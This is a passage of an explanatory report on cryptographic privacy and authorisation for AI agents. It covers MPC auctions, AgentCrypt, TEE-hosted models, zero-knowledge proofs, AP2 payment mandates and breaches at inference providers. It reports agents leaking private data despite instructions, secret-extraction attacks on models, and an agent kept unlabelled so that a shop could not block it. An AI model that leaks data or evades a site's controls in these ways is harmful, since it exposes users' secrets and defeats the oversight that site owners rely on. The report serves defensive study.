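Danisco, the growers' association DKS and a research project called SIMAP therefore ran one server each and did the auctioneer's work together. In a survey after the bidding, 78% of respondents agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important.

### How three servers found a price

Each server held one share of every bid. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 20 tons. The farmer's computer picks a random number, say 7, and adds it to the 20 once, twice and three times. The three servers receive 27, 34 and 41. These numbers lie on a straight line that starts at 20, so any two servers could combine their shares to find the bid. A single server has only one point, and a line through it could start anywhere. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the size of the bid.

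The servers can also multiply secrets. Suppose they hold 8, 13 and 18 as shares of the number 3. Each server multiplies its two shares, which gives 216, 442 and 738. These products lie on a parabola, and three points are enough to find its starting value:

3 × 216 − 3 × 442 + 738 = 60 = 20 × 3.

To keep the 60 secret, each server first splits its product into new shares, and the servers apply the formula to those.

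Farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. As the price rises, supply grows and demand falls, and the auction sets the price where the two are closest. In an example from ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, that price is 199 kroner, at which farmers wanted to buy 2,349 tons and sell about 2,057.

Each server could add up its own shares to get a share of total supply and demand at every price. Comparing supply with demand required multiplications, and therefore messages, so the protocol made as few comparisons as possible. It began with the middle price. If demand exceeded supply there, the final price had to be higher, so the next comparison was in the middle of the upper half. About 12 comparisons are enough, because halving the range 12 times can narrow 4,096 (2¹²) prices to one. The servers could safely announce each result, since anyone who knows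 the final price can work out the results.

A total of 1,229 farmers took part, and production rights for about 25,000 tons changed hands. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) counts some 2,400 bids, since farmers could bid both to buy and to sell. The team didn't time the real computation because it hadn't told the farmers it would take measurements. In tests with random bids on the same three laptops, the computation took less than 15 minutes for 500 bidders and less than an hour and a half for 3,000. In large auctions, the servers spent most of this time decrypting the shares they had received.

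The protocol assumes that no two servers pool their shares and that everyone follows the rules. The organisations didn't suspect each other of cheating. A farmer who wanted to submit a malformed bid would have had to reverse-engineer the bidding program, and the team considered this too unlikely to be worth preventing. That judgement would be unsafe if the bidders were AI agents, which can analyse and rewrite such a program with little effort. Bogetoft and colleagues also describe a version that checks the form of each bid, but it needs longer numbers and more work.

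### AgentCrypt: the model chooses, a program encrypts

The Danish servers computed one fixed function. An AI agent often has to work out from a loosely worded request what to compute and which data to use, and it may reveal private information in the process. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which agents running on GPT-4 leaked private information in 26% of simulated exchanges, and those running on Llama 3 70B in 39%, despite instructions to protect it.

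Newer models may leak less often, but the researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, argue that a better average isn't enough. If a model scores below 100% on a set of known attacks, at least one of those attacks works. Even a perfect score is little evidence that the model would resist an attack designed for that system.

AgentCrypt therefore lets the model choose data but gives it no control over encryption. A conventional program, the "wrapper", fetches the data, checks permissions and encrypts the result. The security analysis assumes that an attacker can steer the model to its worst possible output but cannot change the wrapper. The design puts privacy ahead of correctness, so a mistake by the model may make an answer useless but should not disclose data without permission.

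The first version, from December 2025, had four levels of protection.

| Level | What the receiving agent gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain text | The price of a product |
| 2 | Data that only permitted roles can decrypt | A salary that only the personnel department can read |
| 3 | A computed result that only someone allowed to read every input can decrypt | The average salary in a manager's team |
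| 4 | A result computed on data that stays encrypted throughout | A credit check that combines a person's age with their encrypted income |

The May 2026 revision makes homomorphic encryption, the basis of level 4, an option within level 3. In one test question on encrypted data, a participant in a clinical trial asks for the lowest rate at which anyone complied with the treatment.

1. The participant's agent passes the question to a computing agent.
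2. The computing agent's model sees a list of database names and picks the one for the trial.
3. The model then sees the column headings and the participants' ID numbers, and selects the rows and columns it needs.
4. It picks one of six options: sum or average, minimum, maximum, percentile, retrieval of a single value, or no answer. Here it should pick the minimum.
5. The tool finds the minimum of the encrypted values. It then converts the encrypted result, without decrypting it, into a form that the participant's key can open.
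6. The participant's agent decrypts the answer, 63.61.

The computing agent never sees the compliance rates, but it does see the unencrypted headings and ID numbers. If the IDs were names, it would learn who was in the trial. The participant's agent holds the participant's key, so once it decrypts an answer, encryption no longer protects that answer from the agent's mistakes.

Comparisons are slow on encrypted data. Sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a cloud machine with four virtual processors, while an ordinary program sorts 50 unencrypted numbers in a tiny fraction of a second.

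### What the perfect privacy score means

In the revised version, the agents handled about 84% of 914 scenarios correctly. Their mistakes included picking the wrong database, data or tool. In one variation, which split the databases between two computing agents, they chose the wrong database about 8% of the time. Longer descriptions helped them tell medical databases apart but not financial ones, whose names and headings overlapped too much.

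Karthikeyan and colleagues report that privacy held in every scenario. The design should produce this result because the wrapper encrypts whatever the model selects, so the score confirms that the wrapper worked in the tests but does not measure the model's discretion. A test with a "compliance agent" gives better evidence of that discretion. This agent had instructions to block questions about who ranked highest or lowest. It blocked direct requests for another person's records but let the ranking questions through.

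The guarantee also depends on the permission tag on each piece of data. When the researchers removed some tags and sent 120 queries for the untagged data, the system stopped every time. But it cannot detect a wrong tag, so if someone marks a salary as public, the wrapper will treat it as public.

### What the answer gives away

Suppose a user who may see Alice's salary but not Charlie's submits a query that returns Alice's salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and zero otherwise. The reply would reveal whether Charlie earns more than $100,000, even though it doesn't mention him. AgentCrypt blocks the query because the answer depends on both salaries and is therefore subject to the restrictions on both.

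Applied strictly, this rule would also prevent people from seeing an average unless they could see every salary in it. Some of the tests therefore use a separate, more general permission for statistics, which allows a different kind of leak. Say five employees earn £40,000 on average. One leaves, and the average for the other four is £38,000. The totals are £200,000 and £152,000, so the employee who left earned £48,000. Adding random noise to each average would hide that salary but make the statistics less accurate.

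A single answer can reveal just as much in a negotiation. Suppose a buyer will pay up to £100 for a part and the seller will accept £80 or more. They use MPC to compute the midpoint, £90. The buyer doubles this, subtracts its own limit and gets £80, which is the seller's limit. The seller can work out the buyer's £100 in the same way. This is harmless if they never negotiate again, but if they do, each side will have a good idea of the other's limit.

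If the protocol reported only whether a deal was possible, the buyer would learn that the seller's limit was at most £100, and the seller would learn that the buyer's was at least £80. They would still need a price, so they could fix one in advance, perhaps £90, and use the protocol to check only whether both would accept it.

A yes-or-no protocol is safe only if the buyer cannot keep repeating it. If the seller's limit is a whole number of pounds from £1 to £100, the buyer could find it in seven runs by entering false limits of £50, £75, £88 and so on. To prevent this, a "yes" could commit both sides to the deal, or the seller could cap the number of runs.

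### Why hidden limits may still be false

Even in a single run, a party can gain by entering a false limit, and MPC cannot detect this. If the buyer enters £90 instead of £100, the midpoint falls to £85 and the buyer saves £5.

The seller has the same incentive to exaggerate, and when both do so they can miss a deal that would benefit them both. Suppose each knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. In a well-known equilibrium of this game, the buyer enters two thirds of its limit plus £8.33, and the seller enters two thirds of its limit plus £25. With limits of £100 and £80, the buyer would enter £75 and the seller £78.33. The protocol would report that no deal was possible, although any price between £80 and £100 would benefit both.

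A better pricing rule cannot fully solve this problem. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit and cannot be sure that a deal is worthwhile. They proved that if both act in their own interest, no rule can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes through unless someone trades unwillingly or an outsider adds money. With limits spread evenly from £0 to £100, the best rule captures only about 84% of the possible gains. The theorem holds even with a perfect intermediary, so better cryptography cannot recover the rest.

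A TEE cannot check either side's real limit, just as it could not check the supplier's fallback in an NDAI zone. This is less of a problem in large markets. With 1,229 bidders, one farmer could hardly change the price of beet contracts and so had little reason to bid untruthfully.

### A language model as the trusted third party

MPC needs an exact list of operations, but many questions that agents might want to ask privately can't be written that way. For example, two research groups may want to know whether they are working on the same problem without describing their projects to each other.

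A language model could judge the question, but running one under MPC is very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 100-token reply would take more than eight hours.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the model read the unencrypted data and act as the trusted third party. The two groups would agree on a model, a prompt and strict limits on inputs and outputs. Each would submit an encrypted list of projects, and the model could output only "yes" or "no".

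The researchers, all at Google, set three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one run to the next. Data may move only along agreed routes, and the participants must be able to verify these routes, the model and the prompt. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

To illustrate the ideal case, they imagine a model built into a chip. The participants X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each run to erase its memory. In practice, they suggest using a TEE.

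| | MPC | Model as third party |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Calculations that someone can specify exactly | Open-ended questions about text or images |
| Privacy relies on | Hard mathematical problems or a limit on collusion | An isolated environment and tight limits on output |
| Correctness relies on | A sound protocol and honest inputs | The model's judgement and honest inputs |
| Cost grows with | The number of steps in the calculation | The size of the model and its input |

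Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because proving that an answer is correct requires an exact definition of the correct answer. Bogetoft and colleagues object to secure hardware on practical grounds, because somebody has to install, update and back up a machine that still holds everyone's data in readable form. MPC avoids this problem because no single machine holds all the data in that form.

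A small experiment showed why a model shouldn't do work that a program can do. The Google researchers generated 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and gave each point one of three colours. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, whether any two linked points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the valid colourings. It was more often able to write a correct program to check them. Current models are far stronger, but for a task this precise a program is still cheaper and easier to verify.

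### The first working version

Duddu and He describe their system, published in September 2026, as the first to put this idea into practice. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights in a TEE. The models answered questions about a private document, found the items that several private lists had in common, and searched a private database. A TEE hides the data from the machine's operator but doesn't stop the model from repeating secrets in its answers. When asked questions designed to extract secrets, the models revealed some in 49% to 100% of their answers.

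They added two defences. The first trains the model to keep secrets even when its internal values are disturbed in whatever way is most likely to make it reveal them. The second uses another model, Qwen3-8B, to check each answer and rewrite it if it contains a secret. With both defences, at most 4% of answers to the hostile questions leaked a secret, and at most 5% did when the question asked the model to describe a secret indirectly or spell it out.

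Answering a question about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, checking the answer took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it, when necessary, took 29.4 seconds more. This is slow for a chatbot but much faster than MPC. The models also lost up to about 5 percentage points on general tests, and one became clearly worse at comparing lists.

A 5% leak rate is still a serious risk if an attacker can try repeatedly, because 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. The true rate may also be higher, because the researchers used Qwen3-8B both to catch paraphrased secrets and to judge how many had escaped. It could easily miss the same paraphrase both times. The data's owner also has to mark the secrets in advance.

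Allowing free-text answers removes the strongest protection in the original proposal. A model that can output only "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit per run through its answer, even if an attacker controls the model completely. Timing can also leak information, so Duddu and He make the model generate the same number of tokens for every answer and discard the padding.

### Who designs the protocol

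People designed all the systems above. The Danish team decided how many servers to use, whom to trust and which attacks were too unlikely to matter. ARIA wants agents to make such decisions themselves and distinguishes four levels of ability:

- A security assistant finds information and makes suggestions, while a person decides.
- A security orchestrator plans the work and uses known protocols from approved libraries, but doesn't design new ones.
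- A security engineer designs and implements complex protocols for the situation at hand.
- A security researcher discovers new cryptographic building blocks and new kinds of vulnerability.

For the deal over the £90 part, an orchestrator could correctly set up an existing protocol for comparing two secret numbers. An engineer might build a new protocol that weighed price, delivery date and quality together without revealing any of them.

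ARIA divides the engineer's job into steps. One component describes what a perfect intermediary would do, a second finds a cryptographic protocol that provably does the same, and a third writes the code. An auditor then checks the code against the protocol. A mistake in the first step is especially dangerous because the later steps reproduce it. If the described intermediary announces the midpoint, even a flawless protocol will reveal both limits.

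The evidence from 2026 is stronger for models that write protocols under supervision than for agents that choose them alone. AgentCrypt's agents had only six options and didn't have to choose any cryptography, yet they got about one scenario in six wrong. FlashProve's proof system is close to engineer-level work, and Claude did much of it while a team of specialists directed the project.

ARIA is considering a direct test of the orchestrator's job for its Arena. An agent would receive a security goal and have to select and configure the right protocol from a library. Configuration deserves as much attention as selection, because a misconfigured protocol can still give correct answers. The Danish protocol would find the right price in every trial run even if one company owned two of its three servers and could therefore read every bid.

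An agent that invents a protocol also has to convince the other side to use it. The supplier's agent could recognise a standard protocol from a shared library. If the manufacturer's agent had just written the protocol, the supplier's agent would need a computer-checkable proof and would have to make sure the proof covered the protection it wanted. For routine deals, two orchestrators with the same library would probably reach an agreement sooner than two engineers.

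## Convincing an institution: proofs about records and about authority

No protocol for hidden data can verify that the data is true, so a manufacturer that is responsible for its supply chain needs a third party to vouch for the supplier's emissions and finances. CCTI, which launched on 9 November 2026, is working on this problem. It hypothesizes that agents with cryptographic proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without such proofs, would not.

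Once the two agents agree, the supplier needs to know that the manufacturer's agent is allowed to spend the manufacturer's money.

### A year of emissions in one proof

Suppose the manufacturer buys only from factories that emit at most 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The supplier's factory emitted 210, 180, 240 and 190 tonnes in the four quarters, a total of 820. The supplier would rather not show the quarterly figures, because they reveal when the factory is short of work and might accept a lower price.

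1. A sealed meter measures the gas that the factory burns. It signs each quarter's emissions together with the date.
2. The supplier hashes the four readings with a long random string and sends the result to the manufacturer as a commitment.
3. The supplier's agent produces a zkSNARK. This proves that the committed readings carry valid signatures from the meter, that they cover each quarter exactly once, and that they add up to at most 900.
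4. The manufacturer's agent checks the proof against the commitment, the meter's public key and the limit.

The equations in a zkSNARK can express sums and products, but proving that emissions are at most 900 tonnes takes an extra step. The supplier's margin is 900 − 820 = 80 tonnes. In binary, 80 is 64 + 16, or 0001010000 with ten digits. For each digit d, the proof shows that d × (d − 1) = 0, which is true only if d is 0 or 1. It also shows that the digits, multiplied by 512, 256 and so on down to 1, add up to 900 minus the hidden total. If the factory had emitted 950 tonnes, the margin would be −50, and no choice of digits would add up to that.

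The dates need checking as carefully as the sum. Without that check, a factory over the limit could enter its lowest reading four times.

The same method works for finances. Suppose the manufacturer wants the supplier's short-term assets to be at least 1.5 times its debts due within a year. An auditor has signed accounts that show assets of £620,000 and debts of £400,000 in these categories. Division is awkward in these equations, so the proof shows that twice the assets minus three times the debts is not negative. Here the difference is £1,240,000 − £1,200,000 = £40,000.

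The auditor could sign a statement that the supplier meets the terms, which would need no new cryptography. A proof becomes more useful when the next customer sets a limit of 850 tonnes or a different ratio, because the supplier can answer from the same signed records without paying the auditor again. The commitment also makes it harder to give customers conflicting accounts. If a bank later asks for evidence that the factory was busy, it can insist on a proof about the readings the manufacturer committed to.

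As with other yes-or-no answers about a secret, the supplier should limit how many different thresholds it will answer questions about, and take into account that customers may share the answers they get.

### What the meter cannot see

The proof would still be valid if the supplier had run some of its gas through a pipe that bypassed the meter, moved its dirtiest work to another factory, or extracted the meter's key and signed whatever readings it wanted. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) acknowledges the general problem, that encryption and digital signatures "do not extend to the physical world". ARIA hopes for new building blocks that rest on physics instead of hard mathematical problems, or that store information in DNA instead of bits. These might make a meter harder to forge, but even an unforgeable meter can't measure gas that bypasses it.

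A second record from someone with the opposite interest would help more. The gas company's bills are such a record, because the company loses money if it bills for less than it delivers. Burning natural gas releases roughly 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so 820 tonnes corresponds to about 4.6 million kilowatt-hours. The proof could also show that the bills match the meter to within a few per cent, without revealing either. If the company doesn't sign its bills, a web proof of the supplier's online account could replace the signature. An auditor is a weaker check in this respect, because the supplier pays the auditor.

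CCTI plans to build systems of this kind in two layers. One binds data to its source, and the other combines data from several sources into evidence that doesn't disclose the data itself. ARIA had already funded Kleppmann, at the University of Cambridge, to survey research on cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data in the winter of 2025–26. CCTI describes its goal as verification "without trusted intermediaries", and it's true that nobody has to read the supplier's confidential records on the manufacturer's behalf. But the manufacturer still has to trust the company that made the meter, the person who installed it and the gas company.

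Combining records also makes the total less precise. A steel mill could prove that making the steel for the gears emitted at most 300 tonnes. If the mill actually emitted 250 tonnes, the true total with the supplier's 820 is 1,070. A manufacturer that has only the two upper limits, 300 and 900, would have to record 1,200. The gap grows with every further stage of the supply chain, so a firm that publishes its emissions may insist on seeing the actual figures.

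### A signed permission to buy

The agents now agree on 500 gears at £11.40 each, or £5,700 in total. Payment systems generally assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, so they have no standard way to show the supplier what the manufacturer allowed its agent to do. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide one.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a person has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle it. Either can be "open", which sets limits for a future purchase, or "closed", which approves one particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so conventional programs, not language models, have to verify the mandates.

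AP2's *Flow Examples* explains how an agent can buy something while its principal is away. Applied to the gears, the steps are as follows.

1. A purchasing manager gives the agent its task. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the allowed sellers and items, and an open payment mandate with a budget of £6,000 and the company card. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by conventional software, shows the drafts to the manager. The manager approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs them with the manager's key.
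3. The agent assembles an order. The supplier returns a signed checkout that states the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain the hash of the supplier's checkout, which ties them to this order.
5. The manufacturer's payment provider compares the open and closed payment mandates. Since £5,700 is within the budget, it issues a token for this payment.
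6. The supplier compares the checkout mandates with its own checkout, then passes the token to its payment processor. The processor checks that the payment belongs to the same order.
7. The supplier and the processor send back signed receipts.

A manager who is present can skip the open mandates, look at the final order and approve it directly.

All this needs only ordinary digital signatures and hashes. It doesn't need programmable cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs or multiparty computation, or secure chips, except perhaps one to protect the manager's key. A firm that only wants to know whether an agent may spend £5,700 can check a signed mandate, which is a faster form of purchase order.

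AP2 hides some information through selective disclosure. The signer hashes each field separately with a random string and signs the hashes, and the agent later reveals only the fields a recipient needs. The budget is in the payment mandate, so the supplier doesn't see it while bargaining. However, the supplier's payment processor may see it when checking the payment, and AP2 allows one company to act as both seller and processor. Such a supplier would learn that the manufacturer was willing to pay £6,000, and could ask for more next time. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the price was within a hidden budget, using the same calculation as the emissions proof.

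AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on sellers and items, and developers can add new kinds of limit. The manufacturer could add a rule that the supplier must provide a valid emissions proof, but the supplier would then be judging its own compliance, because under AP2 the seller checks the limits in the checkout mandate. It would be safer for the manufacturer's software to check the proof before the agent can sign anything.

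An agent could also show the same £6,000 mandate to two suppliers and spend £11,400. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection, but a malfunctioning or hijacked agent might ignore that rule. The payment provider could stop the second purchase if it kept a record of the mandates it had already honoured.

Finally, AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign in place of the user, if the recipient lists that company as a trusted provider. The supplier must then trust the provider, which holds the signing key, to report truthfully that the manager agreed. A meter reading depends on its key holder in the same way.

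### The card networks' versions

Mastercard developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, AP2 sets out how agents, shops and payment firms exchange a user's permission. Verifiable Intent, he says, provides evidence of that permission that each of them can check without relying on another company's private logs. It links the user to a key, often one on the user's device, and can show the shop and the card issuer different parts of the same record. It also works with payment protocols other than AP2.

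Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the narrower purpose of letting a shop distinguish an approved agent from an unknown bot. Agents sign their web requests so that the shop can check them. A shop might want this check before it shows an agent its prices, but it needs a mandate only when the agent is ready to buy.

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where work on a common standard continues. Kaushik warns that without coordination, companies will describe consent and its limits in incompatible ways. The manufacturer's suppliers could then interpret a limit such as "no more than £6,000 including delivery" differently.

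### One attribute and no name

A signature identifies its signer, but sometimes a party needs to prove less than its identity. The main example in practice is websites that have to check their visitors' ages. A digital identity document is a list of fields, such as name and date of birth, that a government or bank has signed. Selective disclosure could reveal only that the holder is over 18. But if the holder's phone showed the same hashes and signature on every visit, they would work like a serial number. Two websites could compare them to discover that they had the same visitor, and either site could ask the issuer who the visitor was.

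A zero-knowledge credential removes the serial number. The phone proves that it holds a document with a valid signature from a recognised issuer, and that the document shows the holder is over 18, without revealing the signature. The phone uses fresh randomness in each proof, so two proofs from one phone look no more alike than proofs from two different phones.

Cryptographers had designed such credentials long before, but the designs were hard to deploy. One of them, BBS+, needs a new kind of signature, so issuers would have had to replace their systems. Every phone would also have needed changes to its operating system and security chip, according to Biometric Update's *Google researchers build zero knowledge proof scheme with mDocs*. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and Shelat, 2024) instead constructs proofs about ECDSA, a type of signature that issuers already use. Its proof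 system, Longfellow, combines the sumcheck protocol, which FlashProve also uses, with a proof system called Ligero.

A proof about one ECDSA signature takes about 60 milliseconds, and a proof about a complete identity document takes about 1.2 seconds on a phone. At 60 milliseconds each, the supplier's four meter signatures would add about a quarter of a second to its emissions proof. If the meter signed a reading every hour, a year's 8,760 signatures would take almost nine minutes, so it makes sense for the meter to sign quarterly totals.

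*Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, by Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat, reports that Google Wallet already uses Longfellow and that its users can prove their age to the dating app Bumble. Stapelberg reported in July 2025, in *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*, that Sparkasse, a network of 343 German savings banks with more than 50 million customers, would offer an age-verification service through digital wallets. Google donated the Longfellow software to a body under Linux Foundation Europe in September 2026. Shelat (2026), in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*, says the aim is to let outsiders audit it and use it in any wallet.

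These credentials prevent websites from using the proof to link a person's visits, but websites can still link them in other ways. Bumble can recognise a user by their account, and a network address can also identify a visitor. A teenager can also borrow an adult's unlocked phone. Frigo and colleagues mention internet engineer Eric Rescorla's objection that the proof is only one piece of a much larger architecture.

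For agents, the most useful application may come before a deal. In CCTI's example, the supplier doubts whether the manufacturer is serious about buying. The manufacturer's agent could prove that it acts for a company with a good credit rating before revealing which one. But if nobody can link the agent's visits, it could return repeatedly to probe the supplier's prices. To prevent this, the proof can include a hash of the agent's secret key and the supplier's name. The hash is the same on every visit to this supplier and different everywhere else, so the supplier can count the agent's enquiries without learning who is making them.

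### Who pays for mistakes

Suppose the agent orders the wrong size of gear, but the order is within budget, the supplier is approved and every signature is valid. AP2 lists the parties who might be accountable for an incorrect purchase, including the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer and the payment processor. The mandates and receipts give a court or a card company good evidence of what each party approved, but the protocol's specification leaves dispute handling to others. In this example the evidence shows that the supplier wasn't at fault, but not whether the manufacturer or the agent's developer should bear the loss.

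A mandate also records only what the parties agreed to, not what the supplier delivered. If the right gears never arrive, the manufacturer needs a refund rule or an escrow.

Banks have to identify their customers to comply with money-laundering and sanctions laws. So although an agent can stay anonymous while it looks for a supplier, its principal usually has to be identifiable by the time the agent pays. Knowing the principal doesn't completely identify the agent, because someone can copy an agent along with its key. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, wants work on how to update and revoke an agent's identity when people can copy, modify or merge agents.

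### Shops that refuse agents

An institution may also reject an agent that has valid credentials. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that runs errands for its user, and shopping soon became its main use. Amazon blocked it within weeks. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant entirely.

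*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amazon objected to Muse making purchases without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon's terms require agents to add an identifying line of text to their web requests. Amazon also objected that Muse could view a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asked it to.

The tools already described could address both complaints. Muse could sign its requests, which would be stronger evidence than a line of text that any program can copy. A mandate could limit Muse to one purchase, and Amazon could give it access to the checkout but not the customer's history.

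However, an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts how Perplexity, an AI company, refused to label the shopping assistant in its web browser in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and exclude it. Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store.

An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. But the ruling covers only the hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that an agent breaks its terms of service, and the case continues. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to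 court* (2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

The court relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. They sent instructions to the customer's computer, which did the browsing. Cooley warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay face greater legal risk. Muse runs in virtual machines on Meta's infrastructure, so the ruling may not protect it. Most designs for attested agents carry the same risk because they run the agent on a remote server with a secure chip. These designs give a counterparty the best evidence about an agent, but the agent may have the weakest claim to enter a website whose owner doesn't want it there.

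Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product could skip the advertisements. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on 25 November that the two companies were negotiating over advertising and search results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

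Better evidence about Muse would not settle that dispute, because Amazon would lose the same advertising revenue even to an honest agent. The gear supplier, by contrast, makes its money selling gears, so it has little to lose by dealing with a buyer's agent that can show it is allowed to pay. Industrial suppliers may therefore accept agents sooner than the largest online shops do.

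## Confidential AI services and attacks on their hardware

Attested agents, NDAI zones and the Airlock all rely on a secure chip to keep the machine's operator out. Several large consumer services already do the same. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own processor. WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises unread messages, and Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Google's phones. Each company answers requests on its own servers, which it designs so that its staff cannot read the requests.

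Apple's service runs on Apple's own chips, and Google's runs on its own AI processors. Smaller providers usually combine a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode, which encrypts data sent to and from the GPU and blocks the host machine from accessing the GPU's memory. The first such GPU, the H100, dates from 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on this kind of "private inference", and that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the approach. Miller is also a co-author of the NDAI paper.

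### From the prompt to the answer

Suppose the manufacturer's agent wants an open model to review a confidential contract and chooses a provider such as NEAR AI or Phala. Miller describes the route the request takes.

1. The agent's software checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the prompt for the approved program.
2. If the agent bought the service through a reseller, the reseller passes on the encrypted prompt.
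3. Inside the TEE, a program called a proxy decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model server, which runs the model on the GPU.
4. The answer returns in encrypted form. Public logs keep the attestations, so an auditor can check later which code ran on a given day.

In 2024, Phala's researchers found that the protection slowed typical requests on an H100 GPU by less than 7%, and caused almost no slowdown for large models with long prompts. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, so it affects large models less because they spend most of their time computing inside the GPU.

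One insecure step makes the whole route insecure. At Venice, a reseller, the key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it every time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this flaw in November 2026. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed it.

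### What a promise not to keep data is worth

Most AI providers offer a promise instead of a TEE. Under "zero data retention" (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and replies after answering. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested such promises by planting bait in two million prompts to AI services, as its chief research officer reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and working keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone used a key or followed a link, Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked.

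Intruders stole prompts from three AI inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred keys, and the attacker tested some of the keys within hours. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (ZDR), according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

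Other prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest reseller. A seller there could switch on logging and keep what customers wrote. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the test servers named in the prompts. A Chinese AI lab's systems visited the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

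Dragos didn't name the lab. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ZDR requests, stored the links in logs and automatically visited some of them. It has switched the mechanism off where it has confirmed the problem, and says it found no sign that prompts or replies had reached outsiders. So a company can break its ZDR promise by forgetting to exclude those requests from an automatic system.

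OpenRouter, the service that passed on the Nous Research agent's prompts, announced its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each offering one model from one provider. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter also plans to run tests like Dragos's continually.

These tests detect a leak only when the thief uses the bait. A competitor that read the supplier's gear-hardening process in a stolen prompt would have no reason to use the Amazon key, so there are probably more leaks than the tests detect.

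### When the software defeats the chip

One of the three providers that OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. Miller explains that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The attacker also needed to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly.

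At NEAR AI, the flaw was instead in approved code inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched SGLang process users' requests, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users, and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system that didn't use a TEE.

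The attestation was accurate throughout, since the server was running the published program, which anyone could have checked for the flaw. In August, reviewers at teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, noted that some of SGLang's administrative functions had no password, but they missed two further weaknesses that made this dangerous. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that NEAR AI and Phala share.

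Operators can correct mistakes like these by changing their software. The attacks researchers published in autumn 2025 are harder to deal with because they exploit how server processors protect memory.

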